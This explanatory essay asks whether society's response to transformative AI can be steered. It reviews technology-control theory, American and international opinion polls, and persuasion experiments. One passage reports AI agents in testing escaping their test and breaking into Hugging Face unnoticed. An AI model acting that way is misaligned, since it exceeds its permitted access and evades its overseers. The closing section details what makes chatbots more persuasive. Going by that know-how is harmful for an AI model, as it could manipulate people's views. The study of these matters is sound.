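# Can Society's Response to Transformative AI Be Shaped, and Is There One Right Path?

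## What it means to steer a society, and what a right path would be

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society would match or exceed that of the industrial revolution. Some people would use it and others would refuse to, voters would reward or punish politicians for their stance on it, legislatures would write rules, and investors would move money. Together these reactions make up the societal response to AI. Governments and companies have long steered technologies, with mixed success. Could they, or anyone else, also steer the societal response, so that the public comes to welcome AI, resist it, or insist on slower development? If so, is there one correct path, or are there only paths that suit some goals and some people better than others?

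### The change-agency argument

Ping Zheng and Mohammed-Asif Akhmad made an early version of the claim in *How change agencies can affect our path towards a singularity* (2017). The singularity is the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. "Change agencies" are the actors who can steer research, from researchers and entrepreneurs to government. Zheng and Akhmad argue that these actors determine the direction of future technologies, including artificial general intelligence (a system with the full range of human mental abilities), and that their interactions determine whether the path leads to a singularity or to an "anti-singularity event". In their view, anyone who studies and understands the actors' motives has a means of keeping a singularity under control and using it for social and economic benefit.

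Most of this is hard to dispute, but the last step is weak. Understanding why a company races its rivals helps an observer predict that it will keep racing, but doesn't give the observer a way to stop it. There is also no single actor doing the steering. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on the global governance of AI, locates the difficulty in the word "we", because the actors who do have power over AI have different kinds of it and may have little reason to use it for a common end.

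The argument is also about technology, so applying it to the public requires the further assumption that a population responds to pressure in roughly the way a research programme does. Whether that is plausible depends on how people steer technologies.

### How people steer a technology

Money is the most familiar way to steer a society. When a government taxes wages more than machines, firms have a reason to automate. *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, from the economics research institute INET, therefore proposes lower taxes on labour, possibly a tax on technologies that purely replace workers, and a check on how publicly funded AI research is likely to affect jobs. The economist Daron Acemoglu's programme, as *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes it, also includes stronger bargaining rights and a change in professional norms, to give more prestige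 to projects that create new tasks for workers and less to narrow gains on prediction benchmarks. These measures work at the scale of a nation state, so someone has to win political support for them first. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that an AI tax could put a price on harmful activity and pay for oversight, but that AI is hard to define and measure, and that firms might restructure or relocate instead of doing less harm.

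Governments can also ban technologies. Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* reviews many attempts to ban or restrict them. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it. The United States tried in the 1990s to keep strong encryption from spreading and failed, since code crosses borders easily. It did better against online gambling with a 2006 law that stopped American banks and card companies from processing the payments but left the games alone. None of the bans was fully effective, but Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when hardly anyone wants it, or when a single body decides and enforces. They tend to fail when a technology is cheap, easy to hide and in high demand.

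A subtler way to steer a society is to change the order in which people build things. Sandberg argues that there is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and that the New World would have escaped massive pandemics if they had come first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first articulated the idea of differential technology development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to technologies that raise it. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues think that the idea could guide government research funders, regulators, philanthropists and companies. Order also affects how society responds to a technology, because the first product of its kind often sets the technical standard, influences legislation and shapes what the public thinks of later products.

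In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) deny that any of this changes much. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. As evidence, they point out that inventors keep arriving at the same thing independently, as Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult did in 1886 when they found the same process for smelting aluminium an ocean apart, and that many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to prevent it. They set aside two apparent counterexamples, nuclear power because other fuels could replace it and human cloning because it would take decades or more to yield an advantage.

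Luke Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that a theory with such exemptions cannot be disproved, because whenever people do hold a technology back, the theory's defenders can say that the technology was never decisive. Drago's examples are renewable energy, which governments subsidised while it could not compete with coal, and the Aztecs, who had wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Drago also points out that Mechanize, the company that published the essay on inevitability, is recruiting people to bring about the outcome it calls inevitable.

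Drago seems to have the stronger argument about timing and order, though the stream may still be a fair picture of the very long run. Simultaneous invention is evidence that discoveries follow soon after their prerequisites, but it is much weaker evidence about what a society then does with them. Even Barnett and colleagues grant that delaying or regulating a powerful technology may be possible, and that is a good deal of steering for anyone who lives through the delay.

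### Collingridge's dilemma

Being able to steer a society is of little use to people who do not know which direction to take. David Collingridge, a British academic who studied technology policy, built *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) around this problem. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course easily, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

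Control gets slow partly because companies have come to depend on the technology and will fight for it. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) observes that ordinary users have also grown used to the technology and arranged their social practices around it. Collingridge described a further trap in energy planning, the "hedging circle". Planners assume generous growth in demand, just in case, and build supply to match. Consumers respond to the larger supply by using more, so the assumed growth occurs. Generative AI has followed the general pattern so far, with many risks becoming apparent only after wide deployment, according to work that *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reviews. Waiting can make intervention ineffective as well as more expensive. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a widely used automated stock-trading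 tool, where failures may cascade so fast that a regulator who waits for full information can no longer stop them.

The dilemma does not prove that control is impossible, and Collingridge did not think it did. His remedies, which Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected, are meant to keep it possible to change course. Society would choose options with low fixed costs, so that less is lost if they turn out badly, and prefer many small units to a few enormous ones. It would also keep alternatives available, move in small steps, and let rival interest groups share power, each with a veto. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) instead describes predicting early on what futures a technology might bring and which regulations the people of those futures would find most acceptable. This is more ambitious, since what future people find acceptable will depend in part on what happens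 to them before then.

The historical record is better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, distinguishes knowing about a risk from being able to control it, and reviews some forty years of cases. Regulators managed many new machines and processes fairly well because the pollutants were familiar. Collingridge took nuclear power as the leading example of the dilemma. How nuclear accidents might unfold was poorly understood, but control was unusually strong because there were few plants, competent operators, several layers of safety equipment, and almost no political opposition to strict safety as such.

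Societies have had less success controlling technologies whose harm depends on how people react to them, such as smartphones, which have affected driving and adolescents. They have also had less success when one name covers a loose set of capabilities, because debates become arguments about definitions and rules fail to cover what they were meant to. The article lists AI among these loosely defined technologies. Much of what people fear from AI also depends on human reactions, so AI arguably presents both difficulties. Steering the public's reactions to AI is harder still, because the whole task is to influence what was least predictable in the earlier cases.

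### Four conditions for steering

Consider a very humble case of steering, a thermostat that runs a boiler. It works because four conditions hold:

1. There is a lever, and someone (or something) controls it.
2. The response is measurable.
3. The effect of pulling the lever is predictable, at least in direction and rough size.
4. The effect lasts long enough to matter.

Technologies often meet these conditions fairly well, and more reliably than societies do. A research agency, for example, controls its own budget, can see which projects its money produces, has some idea what a larger grant will do, and can expect a laboratory to keep running after the grant that built it ends.

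People can influence society's response to AI, but nobody controls all the ways of doing so. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises those who want to govern advanced AI to aim for "a modicum of order" rather than expect absolute control over all development. Control over what millions of people think of AI is even more dispersed. Surveys and elections make the response easier to measure than to control, but it is not always clear what to measure, since someone can distrust AI, use it every day and vote for unrelated reasons.

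Societies are harder to predict than machines because people, unlike a boiler, change their behaviour when they discover what someone wants from them. Scheer and Sonnberger, who study the acceptance of energy technologies, argue that when people accept or refuse a technology, they are fundamentally responding to the actors who design, install and govern it. If so, a campaign in favour of AI also tells the public something about whoever is running it, and what people learn may not help the campaign. People can also frustrate a plan without noticing it. When cars became more economical, drivers drove more, which undid up to a third of the fuel savings, by the estimate in *Social Control of Technological Risks*.

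The effects of steering a society may not last, because other people work against them. In 1996 the US Congress barred federal money for research in which scientists create, destroy or harm human embryos. Sandberg recounts that private funders carried on, individual states put up money to keep the research from moving overseas, and the field continues. The same can happen with public opinion. A campaign that moves voters gives its opponents a reason to fund their own, and two effective campaigns may leave the public about where it started. An experiment that measures the effect of one message on its own therefore cannot establish how far a society will move.

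These conditions come in degrees, and an effort too weak to set a country's course for a decade might still decide a close vote. Seeking a lasting effect also conflicts somewhat with Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible. A campaign that permanently settled public opinion on AI would have succeeded at steering, but if opinion had settled on the wrong view, that would be the kind of mistake Collingridge wanted societies to avoid.

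### What "the right path" could mean

If someone did bring the public round to AI, AI would have gained acceptance, meaning that people tolerate, use or support it. It might still lack acceptability, which depends on whether it deserves that acceptance. Taebi (2016) argues in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* that policymakers tend to concentrate on acceptance and can therefore miss ethical problems, especially when risks cross borders or generations. The paper's test case is a nuclear waste repository that several countries would share. A survey could establish whether the neighbours agree to have it, but could not include the people who will live beside the waste centuries from now. Taebi proposes combining acceptance studies with ethical analysis through wide reflective equilibrium, a method from the philosopher John Rawls in which one adjusts particular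 judgements, moral principles and background theories until they fit together.

Shaping is any deliberate attempt to change how society responds to transformative AI. It becomes manipulation when it deceives people or bypasses their judgement instead of giving them reasons.

A path here is a course of AI development over time, including how fast AI is developed, by whom, under what rules and towards what end. If acceptance does not make a path right, "the right path" can still mean the path that is best for a given goal. For example, if the goal is to keep demand for human labour as high as possible over the next twenty years, some mix of taxes and research subsidies will serve it best. Which mix would do so is a question of fact, though it may be very hard to answer.

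The right path can also mean the one that is best from a given standpoint, considering everything a person or group cares about and how much they care about each thing. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) explicitly ask what makes an innovation desirable "from the perspective of workers". They conclude that as progress devalues labour, the benefits of steering first grow, then decline beyond a critical threshold, as the best policy shifts towards redistributing income. A patient waiting for a cure might favour different innovations. Barnett and colleagues, who put great weight on longer lives and material abundance, conclude that society should automate all jobs sooner rather than later. It is also unclear whose standpoints to include. Collingridge wanted the people whom a technology affects to have a say in it, but, as Genus and Stirling point out, he never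 explained how to determine who they are.

Finally, people can mean the path that would be best even if every living person preferred another. Whether such a path exists depends on whether some moral claims are true regardless of people's attitudes, as moral realists believe and relativists deny.

Whether persuasion can change which path is right depends on which of these meanings is used. Persuading people may make a policy easier to pass, but it does not by itself change which policy would raise the demand for labour, and it cannot make a path right independently of what people think. It can change which path is best by the public's own values, because it can change those values. A company could change what people value, satisfy the new values, and truthfully say it had given people what they wanted.

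## What the public thinks of AI, and what has moved opinion since 2021

Most governments, companies and campaign groups rely on polls to tell whether the public's response to AI has changed. In good polls, more Americans are wary of AI than enthusiastic about it, and the gap has widened since 2021. Much of the widening came between late 2022 and the summer of 2023, though it is much harder to say why.

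### How a poll turns attitudes into a number

A pollster picks a sample of people, asks them all the same question with a fixed set of answers, and counts the responses. Some groups answer more readily than others, so the pollster weights the results. If people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of those who answered, each of their answers counts double. The result is a percentage with a margin of error, usually about three percentage points for a sample of one or two thousand. That margin covers only chance variation in who was sampled, not the effects of an unrepresentative sample or a leading question, which may well be bigger problems in polls about AI.

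In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random, for example from a list of home addresses, so that every adult has a known chance of being picked. In an opt-in sample, people sign themselves up. Weighting can correct an opt-in sample's mix of ages, but not whatever made those people join. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), Max Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a probability sample the same question, 3% did. Probability samples cost more, and most research on AI opinion doesn't use them. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), Dreksler, Law and colleagues drew on a database of studies from 2014 to 2023 and found that only 18% of surveys used probability samples, while 43% recruited people online without any quotas or adjustments.

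Survey results also depend on which answers people are offered. In a British government survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, twice as many adults thought AI had more risks than benefits (28%) as thought the opposite (14%), but the largest group (43%) chose a middle answer, that risks and benefits were equal.

Americans can look cautious or competitive about AI depending on how a poll question is worded. In September 2026 Ipsos, polling for Reuters, asked Americans whether it was more important to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Safety was the choice of 73%, and 23% chose staying ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the same week, most respondents to the poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) thought the US must develop AI faster than China. These results may not conflict, because the Reuters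 question forced a choice between safety and speed, and many Americans apparently want both.

### Five surveys of Americans

Roser, who founded the statistics site Our World in Data, looked for recent surveys that used probability samples and found five. They come from Pew, Gallup (with Bentley University), Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, and Ipsos (for ABC News and *The Washington Post*).

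| Pollster, 2026 | What people judged | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March | Harm or good in daily life | 55% | not offered | 34% |
| Gallup, May | Harm or good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Pew, June | Concern or excitement | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Annenberg, June–July | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Ipsos, October | Bad or good for society | 57% | not offered | 42% |

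Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row. In Pew's poll the ratio is more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021, although Pew worded the question slightly differently that year.

How lopsided opinion looks depends heavily on whether a poll offers a middle answer. Pew's and Ipsos's negative shares are only five points apart, but their positive shares are 33 points apart. The questions also differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive, but many people who feel equally concerned and excited seem to favor AI when they have to choose. "Five to one" therefore overstates the hostility. Few of the 42% in the Ipsos poll were enthusiastic, though. Only 2% of respondents called AI extremely good for society, while 17% called it extremely bad.

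Unlike the other series, Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that rates companies, found growing optimism, with 70% of the public expecting AI to be a net positive for society within five years, up from 58% the previous autumn. That is very hard to reconcile with Annenberg's 18%. Annenberg uses a probability sample and offers a middle answer, so it probably measures the level of opinion better. These differences do not explain why Just Capital's own figure rose.

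### Rising use, worsening opinion

Americans are using AI more even as their opinion of it worsens. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in the eleven months to March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Only 21% thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* also reports growing use, with 72% of adults having used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the Rutgers study, said people adopt AI because it is useful, convenient or expected of them.

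A student can reasonably find a chatbot helpful with an essay and still think that AI will be bad for the country. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57% of respondents in the October Ipsos poll called AI bad for society, while 50% called it good for them personally. People are also more pessimistic about jobs in general than about their own. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of workers worried that it would make their own job obsolete.

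Use of AI can also fall. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is unusually informative because 93% of the people interviewed in February and March answered again in June and July. Tracking only one measure over that period would have been misleading, because they moved differently. The share using AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. The share expecting a negative impact on the country did not change significantly (42%, then 39%), while opposition to new data centres nearby rose by about twelve points.

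*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll from May and June 2026 in which 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues. Perhaps many of the 27% were expressing unease rather than making a forecast, since agreeing with a pollster has no consequences. Or perhaps they saw no candidate offering to do anything about it. Either way, advocates who make people more afraid of AI won't necessarily get them to vote on it.

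### How opinion has changed

Pew found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

Although overall concern stayed flat between 2023 and 2026, it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Figures for single age groups are less precise than those for the whole sample, but changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Campaigners who look only at the national total could miss them.

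Gallup's surveys with Bentley University show American opinion of AI improving between 2023 and 2025, then worsening. The *Bentley-Gallup Business in Society Survey* (2025) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good had fallen from 40% in 2023 to 31%, and that the share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use it responsibly had risen ten points, also to 31%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that much of this had reversed a year later, with the harm figure back at 39% and trust down to 27%. Among adults under 30, who did not share in the earlier improvement, the harm figure rose from 30% in 2023 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

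Opinion on AI can improve as well as worsen. How much it improved between 2023 and 2025 is less certain, since Pew found almost no change in those years. But Pew asks how people feel about AI in daily life, while Gallup asks whether it does harm, so people may have decided that AI was doing less damage than they had feared without becoming more excited about it.

### Other countries

Americans seem more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked, according to Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*. British opinion is similar to American opinion. In October 2023, 48% of Britons thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 38% thought the reverse, against 49% and 34% of Americans, according to Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*.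 People in China and India are often more positive.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, offer the most careful comparison, because they put the same questions to at least 2,000 people in each of seven countries in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of invented regulatory proposals and asked which one they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at innovation or safety, whether government or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because these features varied at random, how often people chose proposals with a given feature measures how much that feature matters to them.

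Across all seven countries, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but the preference was too weak to distinguish from chance (p = 0.072, against a conventional cut-off of 0.05). However, China was among the countries with the highest support for regulating AI, and its respondents preferred government to company control and national to international rules. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender and education but were not random, and some Chinese respondents may have been guarded because their government has a declared policy on the subject.

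None of this shows how opinion abroad has changed during 2026. A monthly poll of a thousand Germans would have been ideal, but it ran only from 2020 to 2024.

### Two theories of what moves opinion

In 1988 the geographer Roger Kasperson and several colleagues proposed a theory called the social amplification of risk. Most people only hear about an accident from journalists, scientists, officials, campaigners and friends, each of whom can make it seem more or less serious by dramatising it, finding someone to blame, or ignoring it. People react to the version they hear, and their reactions have further effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits and new rules, which can spread to companies that had nothing to do with the accident. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused no immediate deaths, yet it did lasting damage to the American nuclear industry. Accidents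 with unfamiliar technologies tend to have the widest effects, because people take them as a sign of worse to come.

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon described how an issue gets from public discussion into law. His account has three streams that mostly develop separately: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists have been preparing, and politics, which includes the national mood and who holds office. Occasionally the streams meet, often after a crisis or an election, and a policy window opens in which someone with a proposal ready can get it adopted. The window soon closes because people turn to other issues or come to believe that somebody has dealt with the problem.

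According to these theories, an alarming event should first raise the public's sense of risk, provided enough people pass the alarm on. It may then lead to a law if the politics allow it. The events of 2026 are a reasonable test of these predictions.

### ChatGPT and jobs

The largest recorded shift came well before 2026. Pew's figure rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. British pessimism rose by five points between July 2022 and August 2023, so the cause was probably not specific to American politics. In the same months, prominent researchers signed open letters calling for a pause and warning of extinction, and the polls therefore cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of the warnings.

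Fear about jobs best fits the timing of the worsening in opinion between 2025 and early 2026. Quinnipiac found that the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 56% to 70% in eleven months. In Gallup's series, that share rose from 73% to 79% in a year, and among adults under 30 it rose by 13 points while the harm figure rose by 11. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other respects. The polling firm YouGov surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans for Anthropic in late 2025. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, and an AI going rogue was the least common, at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*.

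That is only a correlation, and the influence may run the other way, since someone who dislikes AI for other reasons will readily believe that it destroys jobs. Fear for jobs is also old. Dreksler and colleagues note that in January 2023, 73% of Americans thought machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, about the same as in April 2015. And between 2023 and 2025, Gallup's harm figure fell by nine points while expectations of job losses barely changed. Fear for jobs may explain much of the recent decline, particularly among the young, but it can't explain how opinion moved in every year.

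### The break-in and the resignation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at first neither company knew. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. In the Reuters poll that closed on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of those calls.

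AI is a very strong test case for Kasperson's theory. The technology was unfamiliar, the people sounding the alarm were insiders, and most of the public was listening, so under the theory opinion should have moved sharply.

Opinion barely moved, at least on the broad questions. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, repeated the March question about harm and good in daily life. The split was 53% to 34%, compared with 55% to 34% in March. In the Reuters series, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question began in March. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives the September poll a margin of error of three points. The margin on the difference between the two polls is larger, roughly four points if the August sample was of similar size, so the rise may be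 real or just noise.

More specific fears may have moved further. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a poll from 18 to 21 September. A question about daily life, like Quinnipiac's, could easily miss a growing fear of catastrophe. But that fear was already growing before these events. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest figures, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If the news amplified the perceived risk, it seems to have done so mainly among liberals, though events in one September can't explain a gap that opened over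 three years.

Several striking results from the autumn have no earlier poll to compare them with. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In October, 73% told Ipsos that there was a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, ahead of 65% for job losses and 33% for extinction. Hacking might already have topped the list in June, so we can't tell whether the break-in put it there. Quinnipiac also found that 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own, which is a little surprising because agents had done that two months earlier.

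A better way to look for an effect is to find a large poll that was under way when the news broke and compare the people who answered just before with those who answered just after. The two groups should be alike in most respects except what they have heard. Even with this method, it would be hard to separate the effects of the resignation, Hubinger's estimate and the companies' calls for a slowdown, which came so close together in September 2026. Judging by the polls above, the warnings did not transform general opinion within three weeks, but they may have had a small effect or a slower one.

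Kasperson's theory can explain this indifference, but perhaps too easily, because it allows signals to fade as well as grow and so could also explain a panic. A simpler explanation is that Coxon's warning told many Americans nothing new. In October 2025, 53% had already told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity.

### Did a policy window open?

In September 2026 there was, in Kingdon's terms, a visible problem and many proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports. On the right, Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, also wanted federal action. The public was sympathetic. In a survey for Politico taken within a week of the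 resignation, 48% favoured a pause in AI development and 31% opposed one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

The obstacle was in Kingdon's third stream, politics. Trump favoured fast development and rejected Sanders's ban, and the House of Representatives was in recess until November. Trump also called the warnings a "hoax", met technology executives at the White House, and announced that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. In Kingdon's account, an announcement like this can close a policy window by leading people to believe that somebody is handling the problem, even if nobody is.

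Kingdon's theory has its own weakness, because a policy window that closes without producing a law is hard to distinguish from one that never opened. But public support for regulation was clearly not what was missing. In March, before the break-in and the resignation, 74% of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll said the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

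## How far texts and chatbots change individual minds

Experiments can isolate the effect of one article or argument, which polls can't do because people hear so many at once. Researchers ask people for their views, have one group read a text or hold a conversation, give another group nothing relevant, and ask everyone again. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, any sizeable difference afterwards comes from the text or conversation. In such experiments, chatbots have shifted political opinions by ten points or more on a 100-point scale. Written messages shift opinions less, and most of the chatbots' effect disappears within months.

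### Articles and talks about AI

Critics often object when journalists and companies describe AI in human terms. They worry that if an article describes a model as "thinking", readers will overestimate what it can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this worry on 815 Americans. Most of them (718) read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either the large language models behind chatbots or recommendation systems like the one that picks videos on YouTube. The articles came in two versions with the same content but different wording. For example, participants read either that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

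The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues asked about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of doctors and teachers, safety testing, and AI's overall effect on society. On twelve of thirteen measures the evidence favoured no effect, and on the other it was inconclusive. An effect too small for this study to detect could still matter across a whole population, and one session can't show the effect of years of reading about machines that "think". Still, changing a few verbs probably won't calm or alarm the public.

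The remaining 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, and some of their views changed. They thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence for each change with a Bayes factor. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinion of AI's effect on society had changed than if it hadn't. For confidence in safety testing, the ratio was about 37. These ratios don't measure how large the changes were.

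Readers' views on whether AI will replace human workers stayed about the same after they read the articles. The result on losing control of AI was inconclusive, which is a little surprising because they had just read about catastrophe. The study also had no control group, since Hou and colleagues compared the 97 readers only with their own earlier answers. The questions on safety testing were different before and after the reading, which may explain some of the change in answers.

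A study of a public event at Harvard in March 2026 has the same weakness and several others. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

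The median exaggerates the change. People chose among seven ranges, including 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each. Only a few people near the middle had to move up one range for the median to rise 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

The audience was also unusual. People who attend a weekday evening talk on AI extinction risk already have some interest in the subject, and their median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Without a control group, it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from sitting among worried people or wanting to be polite to the speaker. Only 89 of about 180 attendees answered both surveys, and if unimpressed people left early, the average rise would look larger than it was.

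The most useful result may be that the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, while the 32 who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. These groups are tiny, but if the pattern holds more widely, warnings about AI will lose force as they become familiar, which would fit the weak response to the warnings of September 2026.

### Extinction, jobs and children

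Some researchers who study AI's present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation, complain that talk of extinction distracts people from those harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this complaint in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, presenting AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

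The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily have been due to chance. People considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

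This is fairly good evidence against the complaint as a claim about individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, notes that this evidence does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A survey respondent can raise one rating without lowering another, but a regulator with a fixed budget can spend more on one issue only by spending less on others.

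Campaigners worry instead that warnings of extinction don't get anyone to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They recommend talking about concrete harms instead. To find out which ones, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling of each four. Messages about jobs did best overall, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

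Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public for stricter AI policy, so they have reason to find out what works. But their test measured which message people prefer, and people may be poor judges of what would change their minds or get them to act. Their focus groups also give reason for caution about the winning theme, because people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The result is consistent with that of Hou and colleagues, since an article about catastrophe can worsen someone's opinion of AI without making them write to a politician.

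### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Unlike an article, a chatbot can reply to a reader's objections. The best evidence on how much this helps comes from British politics, not from debates about AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. The effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

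The average effect was about 9 points. To compare conversation with text, Hackenburg and colleagues also had two of the models write a 200-word message. Reading it moved people by about 7 points, while talking to the same model moved them by about 10.

They then looked for what makes some models more persuasive than others:

- **Size.** A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive.
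- **Post-training.** This is the further training that developers give a model once it has learned to predict text. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, identical in size, differed by 3.5 points because of it.
- **Choosing among replies.** Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on some 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would persuade best. This added 2.3 points to freely downloadable models. It also made a small one about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o.
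- **Prompting.** An instruction to supply facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, compared with a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.
- **Personalisation.** Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added only about 0.4 points.

Much of the fear of AI persuasion is about machines that find each person's weak spot, so the result on personalisation is reassuring. The result on choosing among replies is much less so, because it means a group with little money could build a strong persuader without the cooperation of any large AI company.

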